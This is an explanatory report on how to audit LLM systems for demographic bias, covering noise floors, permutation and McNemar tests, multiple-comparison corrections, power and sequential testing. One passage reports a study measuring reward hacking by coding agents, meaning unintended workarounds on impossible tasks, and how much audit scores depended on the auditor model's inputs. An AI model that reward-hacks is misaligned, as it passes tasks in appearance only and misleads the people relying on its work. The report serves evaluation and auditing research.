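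Caricatures of social groups are easy to find when a language model plays their members. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write scenarios based on everyday activities, then play 20 characters from each of several racial, gender or political groups. Each character chose between two reasonable actions. Only 25% of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. All the non-binary characters made their own name tags instead of taking preprinted ones. In 48.6% of the 506 cases that the researchers collected, every character in at least one group made the same choice.

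The researchers reran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups' relative order stayed the same in 92.8% and 94.1% of them, respectively. Switching models would therefore probably not solve the problem. The 506 cases don't show how common the problem is, because GPT-5.4 could regenerate a failed scenario up to three times to find a difference.

These stereotypes could spoil a matched test in which agents play the applicants. GPT-5.4's Native American characters, for instance, tended to prefer informal channels to forms and apps. If one of them texted a clinic while a white character used the booking page, the auditor would be comparing two channels as well as two races. The auditor can avoid this by writing the messages in advance, or by giving the agent the same persona in both versions and changing only what the target system sees, as Morosini and colleagues did.

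The wording of the cases can also introduce stereotypes. Alexander and colleagues had two people read the scenarios without knowing which trait each was meant to test. If both guessed correctly, the researchers discussed the scenario, and they excluded 26 of the 40 they discussed. In a test of race, for example, they ruled out contrasting "exploring international foods" with "browsing local products" because this could associate race with foreignness.

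Using models as judges can add errors to an audit. In Arcuschin and colleagues' pipeline, GPT-5-mini classified whether a model's reasoning cited a concept, and it matched the human consensus on 84 of 100 samples. In most of its errors, it marked a concept as cited when the humans had not, which made the pipeline more likely to miss a hidden bias than to report a false one. While developing CAB, Staab and colleagues found that judges misclassified discussion of a stereotype as endorsement, and that some generated questions led the judge to report bias falsely.

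They addressed this by scoring bias and acknowledgment separately and by screening the questions themselves. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 rescore the answers about sex, and its ratings differed little from those of GPT-5-mini, the original judge. This makes it less likely that one model's quirks produced the results, though both models could make the same mistakes. The original judge's scores also correlated well with human judgments in a study with 47 participants, which is better evidence. Judges matter less when the target system answers with yes, no or a number, because a program can compare these answers directly.

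Language models also repeat themselves. Early versions of Staab and colleagues' generator kept returning to similar topics, so they set quotas for different subjects.

A harder problem is that the result can change with the material the auditor agent receives. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied this in Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a situation, a target model responds and a judge scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. They audited how coding agents behave, not demographic bias, but an agent that invents its own bias tests could have the same weakness.

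One behaviour they measured was reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. Each average below comes from 20 audits of Grok 4.5.

| Auditor model | No extra material | With a real codebase | With records of the target's earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Slater and colleagues found that the same target system could look almost free of reward hacking or thoroughly prone to it. Including records of earlier behaviour made it look more prone, but the records came with an abstract describing the benchmark that produced them, and the abstract alone reproduced most of the increase. When the researchers described reward hacking differently, the records no longer made a difference on their main scale. The three judge models agreed only moderately, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale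 where 1 is perfect agreement.

Matched sets provide some protection, because both copies of a case come from the same auditor and the same instructions. But the flip rate still depends on which cases the auditor agent chooses. Comparisons between two products, or two versions of one product, should therefore use the same saved cases for both. Slater and colleagues also recommend trying several auditor models before the main audit.

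### What human reviewers add

Adding a person to the process doesn't guarantee an independent check. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students to look for failures, including bias, in a shopping chatbot, with and without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions raised the average success rate from 4.0% to 14.2% and led the students to try more kinds of attack. But six students said the suggestions had anchored their later attempts, and one described starting to write prompts in the model's style.

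The students were less useful as a check on the AI's judgments. A detector model flagged failures in 275 of 310 turns, but only 51 of the 310 attempts counted as successful. Even so, students recorded the same category as the detector in 96% of the flagged turns, and they submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. Having reviewers record their own verdicts before seeing the model's would probably help. Practitioners who later examined the results wanted to evaluate the auditing agents too.

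Alexander and colleagues instead asked 500 US adults to compare pairs of cases from the atlas and choose which should have priority for review, collecting 8,010 choices. People who saw the same pair agreed 52.9% of the time, little more than chance. Their combined choices were more informative, with 70 of the 306 cases standing out as higher or lower priority, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

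Reviewers tended to prioritise high-stakes decisions and cases where a whole group behaved identically. The size of the gap between groups influenced them only in cases about political ideology, so ranking cases by gap size alone would have missed much of what concerned them. They also noticed implications that the size of a gap doesn't show. For example, one reviewer saw that a seemingly trivial scenario about visiting a tent at a fishing tournament portrayed Native Americans as less outgoing than Hispanic people.

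Some reviewers accepted familiar stereotypes. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One reviewer objected that this made women seem scared, but another thought it "definitely fits". In another case, male characters called caregivers more often than female ones did, and a third reviewer thought the numbers must be wrong because women are more attentive to children. Of the 451 explanations the researchers analysed, 13 endorsed a difference by appealing to a stereotype and nine rejected one for contradicting a stereotype. These numbers are small, but they include only stereotypes that people put into words.

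Cases about gender identity received the lowest priority overall. The name-tag case ranked 276th of 306, even though all the non-binary characters behaved identically, a pattern that usually drew reviewers' attention. The study doesn't establish why, but some reviewers found it believable that non-binary people would want more privacy. Alexander and colleagues recommend including people from the groups the cases portray and keeping dissenting explanations alongside the ranking, so that a majority's assumptions don't determine which cases get investigated.

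## Telling a disparity from noise

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. If an applicant passes as Emily and fails as Lakisha, the name could be the reason, or the model might have given two different answers even if the name had stayed the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often answers change by running a medical agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 ten times on each of 16 invented patients. With nothing changed between runs, the agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons. The figure was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

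Part of this variation is deliberate, because models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, a model should always pick the most likely word, and three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer repeated every decision exactly at that setting. A model they reached over the internet still gave different decisions in 2.3% of comparisons. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the server rounds its calculations. The remaining variation can be very small. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, 2 of 499 repeated cases got a different urgency level at temperature zero.

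An audit run at temperature zero, where the model always gives its most likely answer, may test a different system from the one in use. Suppose changing the name on an application lowers the chance of approval from 51% to 49%. A lender whose system samples its answers would approve 2 fewer of every 100 such applicants under the second name. At temperature zero, the system would approve all of them under the first name and none under the second.

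### Separating the group effect from the noise

Morla and colleagues describe a score as a sum of parts:

X = μ + α + β + ε

Here μ is the overall average, and α is the profile effect, which accounts for some candidates being stronger than others. β is the group effect, which the audit is meant to measure, and ε is noise that changes with every call.

In a matched set, every name appears on the same profile, so subtracting one score from another removes the profile effect but not the noise. If a résumé scores 74 under one name and 68 under another, the auditor cannot tell from one call each whether the 6 points come from the name (β) or from noise (ε). Repeating an identical call shows how large the noise is, because nothing else differs between the calls. If the résumé scores 69, 75, 66 and 72 under the same name, a 6-point gap between names could easily be noise. Averaging the repeats also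 reduces the noise, since the average of four calls varies half as much as a single call.

For yes-or-no decisions, the noise floor is the flip rate between identical inputs. Bellibatlu and colleagues work out how it relates to the flip rate between groups. If the chance of approval is p under one name and q under the other, then

expected flip rate = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The part in brackets contains the two names' noise floors, and the group effect adds only (p − q)². With approval chances of 50% and 60%, the average noise floor is 49% and the expected flip rate is 50%. A ten-point disadvantage, which would be a serious disparity, raises the flip rate by only one point. A flip rate close to the noise floor is therefore not evidence of fairness, and the auditor also needs to check which group the flips favour.

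The noise floor must come from the same kind of comparison as the flip rate. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, one model, ministral-3, changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.1% of identical reruns but in only 7.6% of pairs where the patient's stated race or sex changed. These rates were not comparable because the two patients in a pair shared a random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, while the reruns used different seeds. When the researchers compared patients across different seeds, the flip rate was 18.8%, close to the 17.1% noise floor.

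### The range error in AgentFairBench

AgentFairBench, the test by Morla and colleagues, shows how easily an auditor can mistake noise for bias. It presents each profile under names that suggest six groups: white, Black and Hispanic men and women. In the hiring task, the model decides whether to interview the candidate and gives a score from 0 to 100.

In an early draft, the researchers divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the difference between two identical runs. They interpreted the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. It was almost entirely an artefact, because the range of six noisy scores is normally larger than the difference between two, even if all six come from the same distribution.

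To see how much larger, pick any score x and ask whether it lies between the lowest and highest of k results. It does unless all k results fall below x or all k fall above it. If F(x) is the chance that one result falls below x, the chance that x lies inside the range is 1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k. Adding this up over all possible scores gives the expected range:

E[range of k] = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

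If noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the highest and lowest results is 1.128σ for two results and 2.534σ for six. With a σ of 5 points, the expected difference between two runs is 5.6 points. The expected range across six groups is 12.7 points, or 2.25 times as large, even without bias.

The same thing happens when an auditor counts the matched sets in which the six decisions are not all the same. The last column below assumes that each candidate has a 10% chance of acceptance, regardless of name.

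| Groups | Expected score range (σ = 5) | Ratio to a two-run difference | Sets with mixed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.00 | 18% |
| 4 | 10.3 | 1.82 | 34% |
| 6 | 12.7 | 2.25 | 47% |
| 10 | 15.4 | 2.73 | 65% |

By June 2026, Morla and colleagues had identified the error, and their pilot of 864 decisions on one model showed no demographic effect above the noise. A later version, with 7,909 decisions on four models, builds the noise floor from repeated calls instead of assuming a normal distribution:

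1. For each profile and name, subtract the average of the repeated scores, which leaves only noise.
2. Divide each result by the typical noise for that profile and pool the results.
3. For each profile, draw six values from the pool, multiply them by that profile's typical noise, and take the range.
4. Average these ranges to get the spread that six groups would show with no group effect.

The rescaling in steps 2 and 3 matters because some profiles get much steadier scores than others. Mixing profiles without rescaling would make the floor too high and could hide a disparity.

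When Claude Haiku assessed job candidates directly, its scores for the same candidate spanned 11.6 points on average across the six names, about the spread that noise alone would produce (a ratio of 0.98). Across 40 comparisons, 32 of the uncorrected ratios were above 1, compared with 10 after correction. Most of those 10 came from Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers ran at temperature zero. Its repeated answers were so similar that the noise floor was near zero, and dividing by a number near zero makes the ratio unreliable.

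### Shuffling the labels

A wide spread is only one sign of a group effect. If one group scores two points lower on nearly every profile, the spread may hardly change, but the consistency would be hard to explain by chance. Morla and colleagues look for this with a randomisation test. If the names have no effect, a profile's six scores were equally likely to be matched to the six names in any order. They therefore shuffle the group labels within each matched set 10,000 times. After each shuffle, they recalculate each group's average across all the sets and record the gap between the highest and lowest averages. The p-value is, in effect, the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

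The test doesn't assume that the noise is normally distributed. Shuffling labels within sets also keeps strong profiles from being mistaken for favoured groups, which could happen if the labels moved between profiles.

A permutation test needs a statistic that can change when the group labels are shuffled. Suppose one candidate's scores are 61, 64, 66, 70, 71 and 73. However the auditor rearranges the labels, the range is still 12, so a test based on the range always gives a p-value of 1, even for a badly biased system. The gap between group averages does change, because a group that usually receives the lowest score no longer does so after shuffling.

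The final study tested Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and Llama 3.1 8B under several sets of instructions, such as to decide directly or to simulate a panel discussion. Of 34 combinations of model, task and instructions, four showed a group effect after correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring: Sonnet and Llama when deciding directly, and Sonnet and Fable with a simulated panel. In all four, candidates with names suggesting white men scored lowest, between 1.44 and 2.67 points below the highest-scoring group, but none of the spreads was clearly above its noise floor.

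An effect of this size can still matter near a cutoff. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50.0% of candidates with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77. But this was the only ratio below 0.8 among the 34 combinations, and it came from just 24 synthetic profiles.

The evidence that the groups differ is stronger than the evidence about which group is responsible. The randomisation test doesn't identify the group, and each group had only five names, so a few unusual names could have produced the pattern. Two further results narrowly missed significance. One put white men lowest, and the other put Black men lowest, with a larger gap of 4.54 points. White men also came last on both the 12 original hiring profiles and the 12 that the researchers added later. Morla and colleagues give this a probability of 0.028, or 1/36, which would be right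 if they had predicted that white men would come last. Without that prediction, the relevant figure is the chance that any one group would come last both times, which is 1/6.

### Testing the direction of flips

McNemar's test is the standard choice when there are two groups and a yes-or-no decision. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 résumés to a screening program, each once under a white name and once under a Black name. The program gives both versions the same decision in 960 pairs and different decisions in 40. Of those 40, 28 favour the white name and 12 favour the Black name.

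The 960 agreements say nothing about direction, so the test uses only the flips. If the names had no effect, each flip would be as likely to favour one name as the other. The test statistic is

(28 − 12)² / (28 + 12) = 256/40 = 6.4

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. (An exact calculation, like the one for 40 coin tosses, gives 0.017.) The net effect is 16 decisions in 1,000, or 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.8.

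Noise makes the test less sensitive but doesn't bias it, because random flips go both ways equally often. Even if identical reruns differed just as often, in 4% of pairs, the 28–12 split would still be evidence of an effect. Like the average gap between groups, the test can miss effects that cancel out. Repeating the calls for each case, or testing different kinds of job separately, could reveal these effects.

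### Testing many groups at once

Most audits make more than one comparison. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on a system with no bias has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests the threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so the hiring result above, with a p-value of about 0.01, is no longer significant. The correction keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%, but it discards many real effects. Arcuschin and colleagues used it with McNemar's test to decide which traits to report, and they acknowledge that their pipeline probably missed smaller biases as a result.

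False-discovery control is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, usually to 5%. Kline and colleagues used it to identify firms that discriminated. In the common Benjamini–Hochberg version, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of 20 with 0.05 × i/20. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its threshold and reports that finding and all those with smaller p-values.

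Suppose an audit runs 20 tests. The five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.001, 0.003, 0.006 and 0.011, and the rest are above 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for every test, so only the first two results are significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the fifth-smallest p-value is 0.05 × 5/20 = 0.0125, so all five are significant. If 0.011 were the only p-value below 0.05, its threshold would be 0.0025 under either method, and it would not be significant. False-discovery control, such as Benjamini–Hochberg, works well for listing disparities to investigate, while Bonferroni is safer when a single false finding would do serious harm.

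The result also depends on which tests the auditor counts together. The pain-management audit made 1,386 comparisons, and none survived false-discovery control across the whole study. When the researchers corrected separately within each small group of seven comparisons, six survived, all of them showing higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients than for white men. Morla and colleagues changed their grouping after noticing that the original plan counted some overlapping data twice. They report four significant results under the new grouping and say that the old one would have given six. An auditor should fix the grouping before seeing the results, and should include the comparisons that found nothing. (The number of cases should also be fixed in advance, unless the audit uses a stopping rule that allows for repeated looks at the data.)

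### A thousand calls are not a thousand cases

A small p-value can also come from counting the same evidence many times. Suppose an auditor calls the model 1,000 times, half under each group's names, using only 12 profiles. That gives 500 pairs, about 42 per profile. The model may respond to names more strongly on some profiles than on others, and repeating the same 12 doesn't show how it would respond to names on other profiles.

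Suppose the true gap between the groups varies from profile to profile with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each call has 5 points of noise. The difference between two calls then has a noise variance of 5² + 5² = 50. The standard error of the average gap is

√(4²/12 + 50/500) = 1.20 points

An analyst who treated the 500 pairs as independent would get a standard error of √((16 + 50)/500) = 0.36 points, less than a third of the correct value. A one-point gap would then look highly significant, although it is well within the margin of error. The 0.36 figure would be correct for 500 different profiles with one pair each. With 12 profiles, the standard error cannot fall below 1.15 points, however many times the calls are repeated.

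The remedy is to treat the profile as the unit of analysis. The auditor can average the results within each profile first, or estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole profiles. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which serve the same purpose in tests of language models, and the software library *evalci* (2026) implements them. The mistake is apparently common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

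With very few cases, a significant result may be impossible. Part of the pain-management audit used six. The researchers averaged the difference within each case and asked how surprising the pattern of positive and negative averages would be if there were no bias. Six cases have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, so even if all six averages have the same sign, the two-sided p-value is 2/64 = 0.031. The correction for seven comparisons required a p-value below 0.05/7 = 0.007, so no result on those cases could have passed, however large the bias. The main conclusions therefore rest on 50 other cases written by a clinician.

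### The smallest effect an audit could detect

An audit that finds nothing may just have been too small. Before running it, the auditor should work out its power, the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. A convenient summary is the smallest difference that the audit would detect 80% of the time at the usual 5% threshold:

smallest detectable difference = 2.80 × standard error

(The 2.80 is 1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for 80% power.) In the example with 12 profiles, this is 2.80 × 1.20 = 3.4 points. With 500 profiles and the same 1,000 calls, it is 1.0 point.

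For decisions, the standard error depends mainly on the flip rate. With 1,000 independent pairs and a flip rate of 4%, the standard error is √(0.04/1,000), or 0.63 percentage points, so the smallest detectable gap is about 1.8 points. Detecting a gap of 0.5 points would take roughly 12,500 pairs.

The best use of a fixed budget depends on where the variation comes from. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that when researchers compare language models on the same questions, noise in the answers is typically larger than noise from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers then helps a great deal. But if the group effect varies widely between profiles, adding new profiles helps more.

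Morla and colleagues simulated their test, assuming that one group scores lower than the rest. With 24 profiles and two calls per name, the test would detect a penalty of 0.8 noise standard deviations 98% of the time, but a penalty of 0.5 only 66% of the time. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, those penalties are 4 and 2.5 points. They recommend at least 36 profiles with three calls each, which would detect the smaller penalty 97% of the time.

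Intersectional groups make disparities harder to tell from noise. If an auditor with a budget of 2,400 calls moves from two groups to twelve, such as six ethnic groups divided by gender, the number of profiles falls from 1,200 to 200, which multiplies the standard error by √6, or about 2.4. The number of possible comparisons between groups rises from 1 to 66, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them raises the 2.80 in the formula to about 4.2. Together, these changes make the smallest detectable difference about 3.7 times as large. Comparing each group only with a reference group chosen in advance would reduce the number of tests to 11.

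Small groups also produce rates that look more different than they are. In one AgentFairBench condition, the model could request more information before deciding, and Claude Haiku did so for 16.7% of candidates with Black women's names and 10.0% of those with white men's names. But Morla and colleagues had only 60 observations per group, so those rates represent ten requests and six. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 9.3% to 28.0% for Black women's names and from 4.7% to 20.1% for white men's names. An auditor can generate more test cases to narrow such intervals, but can't add people to real records, which may include only a handful of older Hispanic women.

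### Showing that a disparity is small

An audit that finds no disparity hasn't shown that none exists. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) points out that under an ordinary significance test, a company passes unless the data provide strong enough evidence of a disparity, so real disparities can go undetected in small datasets. A very large audit, by contrast, can flag a gap too small to matter.

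An equivalence test presumes that the system has an unacceptable disparity unless the data show otherwise. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest tolerable disparity, and then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one for a gap above the margin in favour of the first group and one for the same gap in favour of the second. At the 5% level, the system passes if the 90% confidence interval for the disparity lies within the margin in both directions.

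In the McNemar example, the 90% interval for the gap is about 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points, so the system passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 2. The data support both the conclusion that the program favours white names and the conclusion that it does so by less than 3 points. Because the margin can determine whether a system passes, the auditor should choose it before seeing the results and explain why a smaller disparity would be acceptable.

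The pain-management audit was more precise for pain ratings than for opioid offers. On the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. For opioid offers, the researchers could not rule out a gap of ten percentage points in 9 of 238 comparisons, or a gap of five points in 68. Some of the comparisons that passed are also weak evidence of equal treatment, because about half of the model configurations offered the reference patient an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room for another patient to be offered one more often.

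*The Audit Decides the Verdict* set its margin at 0.067 positions, the ranking penalty that an earlier study had found for some minority applicants. The first estimate for Black applicants in hiring was too imprecise to rule out a penalty that large, so Vohra and Ravikiran collected 600 more sets of four candidates. The combined data indicated that any penalty was unlikely to exceed 0.052 positions, which is within the margin. They had fixed the margin beforehand, but they disclose that they decided to collect more data after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, the smallest detectable differences were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so the audit could easily have missed a penalty of 0.067.

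These calculations assume that the audit works as intended. A planted disparity, meaning a bias of known size added on purpose, can test this. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
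| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted disparities, but the intervals for the two smallest include zero. This check shows that the analysis would detect a large disparity. The hiring conclusion about 0.067 positions depends instead on the equivalence test.

A disparity planted to test an audit should be about as large as the smallest one that matters. Morla and colleagues check their software with a simulated model that deducts 25 points from Black women's scores, and with another that ignores names and should show no disparity. Both checks can reveal programming errors. But 25 points is more than nine times the largest gap among their four significant hiring results, so detecting it is little evidence that the audit would detect a 2-point gap.

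Where the auditor adds the known bias also matters. Subtracting 2 points from one group's recorded scores tests only the statistics. That check would succeed even if the target system never received the names, perhaps because an earlier program removed them. The auditor can test the whole process, from the written case to the final estimate, by adding the penalty inside a copy of the target system so that it applies only when the system receives a name from the chosen group. This usually requires the developer's cooperation. An outsider can instead build a stand-in that reads the same cases and applies a known penalty, which tests everything except the target system.

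## Estimating a disparity with few queries or after a search

McNemar's test and other standard tests assume that the auditor chose the cases, and how many to send, before seeing any answers. Automated audits often violate this assumption by searching for failures, rewriting cases that show no disparity, and stopping when the evidence looks strong enough. These practices save queries, but they can make ordinary estimates and p-values badly wrong unless the auditor corrects for them.

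### How a search distorts the result

Suppose 10% of the résumés sent to a screening program are borderline. The program's decision changes with the name on 40% of the borderline résumés and 1% of the others, so the overall flip rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1% = 4.9%. An adaptive search soon starts sending more borderline résumés because they produce more flips. If it tests 100 pairs, each the same résumé under two names, and 80 are borderline, about 32% of the pairs will flip, more than six times the true rate. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that results from such a search can't support conclusions about average performance, even within one subgroup, because the search may favour difficult cases there too.

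Repeated attempts can also produce findings where no disparity exists. Suppose an auditor agent tests a scenario at the 5% level and, if the result isn't significant, rewrites and retests it up to three times. If the system treats the groups identically and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. Alexander and colleagues allowed this many rewrites when building their atlas and did not adjust the p-values.

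Even when a disparity is real, the largest effects found in a search tend to shrink on retest. Suppose a program has a true gap of 1 percentage point in each of 20 kinds of job, and the audit measures each gap with a standard error of 1 point. The largest of the 20 estimates will average about 2.9 points, but retests of that job will average 1 point, because the auditor picked the job where random error added the most. Reporting only significant results has a similar effect. With this standard error, an estimate must exceed 1.96 points to be significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction is at least about twice the true gap.

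### Confirming on fresh cases

The simplest remedy is to treat the search as a source of hypotheses and test them on new cases. The auditor writes down the claim, for example that the program advances fewer women than men among nurses with a career break, and the population it covers. They then draw cases from that population at random and run the test once. The population might be last year's nursing applicants, or every résumé that a given set of templates can produce. Small variants of the cases the search found do not count as new cases, because they share whatever made the originals unusual.

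Arcuschin and colleagues keep the two stages apart by showing the model that proposes traits only 30 cases per task, then testing each trait on 766 to 2,500 cases. A separate confirmation stage also reduces the correction needed for multiple tests. If an auditor searches through 200 possible disparities and tests three of them on fresh cases, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/3 instead of 0.05/200. The auditor should report all three results, including any that fail.

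### Weighting cases by how they were chosen

An auditor can sometimes recover a rate from the search by giving less weight to the cases it oversampled. In the résumé example, borderline cases make up 10% of the résumés but 80% of the test, so each should count as 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 of a case. Each of the others should count as 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 cases. The weighted flip rate then averages 4.9%, which is the correct rate.

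The weights are more complicated when a search picks cases one at a time from a fixed pool, because its preferences change as it learns. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) derives a formula for this situation, which *Active Testing* (2021) applies to the evaluation of models:

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

Here v is the weight of the m-th case tested, q is the probability that the search would pick that case at step m, N is the number of cases in the pool and M is the total number the auditor tests. To estimate the flip rate, the auditor adds up the weights of the pairs that flipped and divides by M.

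If the search picks pairs at random, every weight is 1. Suppose it tests 100 pairs from a pool of 1,000. If the first pair it picked was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random selection, that pair gets a weight of 0.19. If it was a tenth as likely, it gets a weight of 9.1. The estimate is correct on average however the search adapts, as long as every remaining pair has some chance of selection at each step.

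Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, reduce the uncertainty further by using a model that takes little compute to predict the result for every case in the pool. They then use the weighted sample to estimate only the error in those predictions. At the best setting, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the errors in the original estimate and those in the prediction-based correction. A correlation of 0.8 would remove 64% of the variance. With a fixed setting, poor predictions can make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. They tested the method on numerical prediction and image classification, not on bias audits.

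None of this helps with an auditor agent that writes each case from scratch, since nobody knows how likely it was to write that case. Auditors need to confirm its discoveries on fresh cases.

Weights also help when the test cases don't match the people the system handles. Suppose an auditor generates equal numbers of entry-level and senior applicants. Changing the name lowers the selection rate by 1 point for entry-level applicants and 5 points for senior ones, an average drop of 3 points. If 90% of real applicants are entry-level, entry-level cases should get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and senior cases a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted average drop is 1.4 points.

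Uneven weights reduce precision. If the individual results are about equally noisy, 1,000 pairs weighted this way give about as precise an estimate as 610 pairs with equal weights. Reweighting also corrects only for characteristics the auditor has recorded, and it can't represent a kind of applicant who is missing from the test. The right population depends on the question. An estimate of how many Black applicants a program turns away because of their names should use weights that match the résumés of Black applicants, not those of all applicants.

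### Stopping early

An auditor who plans to send 1,000 pairs may see strong evidence of a disparity after 300. Stopping there saves money, but checking repeatedly with an ordinary test makes a false finding more likely. When there is no disparity, four evenly spaced checks at the 5% level produce a false finding about 12.6% of the time, and an auditor who kept sending pairs and checking forever would eventually get one.

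The O'Brien–Fleming method, which comes from clinical trials, addresses this by demanding much stronger evidence at the start:

α(t) = 2[1 − Φ(z/√t)]

Here t is the share of the planned data collected so far, z is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After a quarter of the data, z/√t is 1.96/0.5 = 3.92, which gives a threshold of about 0.00009. The threshold rises to 0.0056 at the halfway point and 0.05 at the end.

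The value α(t) is the total risk of a false finding allowed up to that point, so the last threshold should be slightly below 0.05. Arcuschin and colleagues compare their p-values with α(t) directly. With four evenly spaced checks, this would raise the overall risk from 5% to just under 6%. The excess should be smaller in their audit because they had already made the threshold much stricter to account for the number of traits.

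Their pipeline also drops a trait if, once at least 25 pairs have produced different decisions, simulations give it less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. The two stopping rules saved about a third of the calls to the model. However, an audit that stops early because the evidence is strong tends to overestimate the gap, since chance results that exaggerate the gap make stopping more likely. Early stopping is therefore better suited to detecting a disparity than to measuring it.

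### Tests that remain valid whenever the auditor stops

O'Brien–Fleming requires a planned total, but an auditor monitoring a deployed system may not have one. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that the auditor can check after every answer and stop at any time. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the system is fair. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and updates it after each comparison:

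new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁)]

Y₀ and Y₁ are the decisions for the two groups, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The auditor chooses λ, the size and direction of the bet, before seeing the decisions. If the groups have equal acceptance rates, no betting strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who rejects the claim of fairness at $20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false finding, however often they check.

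In the earlier McNemar example, 28 flips favoured the white name and 12 the Black name. An auditor who always stakes half their wealth on the white name multiplies that wealth by 1.5 after each of the 28 and by 0.5 after each of the 12. Matching decisions leave it unchanged. The final wealth is 1.5²⁸ × 0.5¹² = $20.81, just enough to reject. McNemar's test rejects by a wider margin on the same data, with a p-value of about 0.01, but it is valid only if the auditor fixed the 1,000 pairs in advance. This auditor also guessed the direction correctly, whereas Chugg and colleagues' program starts with no bet and learns λ from earlier results, so it would usually need more data.

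One study compared a betting-based test with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the conventional tests produced false findings far too often, in some cases more than half the time. Halving the significance threshold for each new batch fixed this when the system stayed the same, but made the conventional tests slower than the betting-based one.

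They also combined betting with reweighting. In one experiment, they sampled people unevenly from four regions and weighted the results to match the population. The test took longer than it did with uniform sampling but kept its guarantee. If the auditor has only an estimate of the population, the guarantee requires a bound on the estimate's error, and a looser bound makes the test longer.

To allow for a tolerable gap ε, the auditor splits the $1 into two bets, one for each direction, and subtracts ε from the difference each time. The expected number of comparisons then grows roughly with 1/(Δ − ε)², where Δ is the true gap, so detecting a system whose gap is just over ε can take a very large number of comparisons.

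Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, show how large this effect can be. They audited models that predict income, using up to 4,000 queries and a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the gap between men and women. Every gap in the table exceeds that tolerance. The first and last rows describe the same model, and the middle row describes a different one.

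| Measure | True gap (points) | Average queries | Runs that found the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 17.2 | 191 | 100% |
| Selection rate | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% |
| Equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% |

The remaining runs ended without a verdict. The test used likelihood ratios instead of bets, and its stopping limits are working thresholds with no exact error guarantee. In the second case, an auditor who could see the model's raw scores before conversion to probabilities needed only 708 queries, though a gap in raw scores is not quite the same as a gap in decisions.

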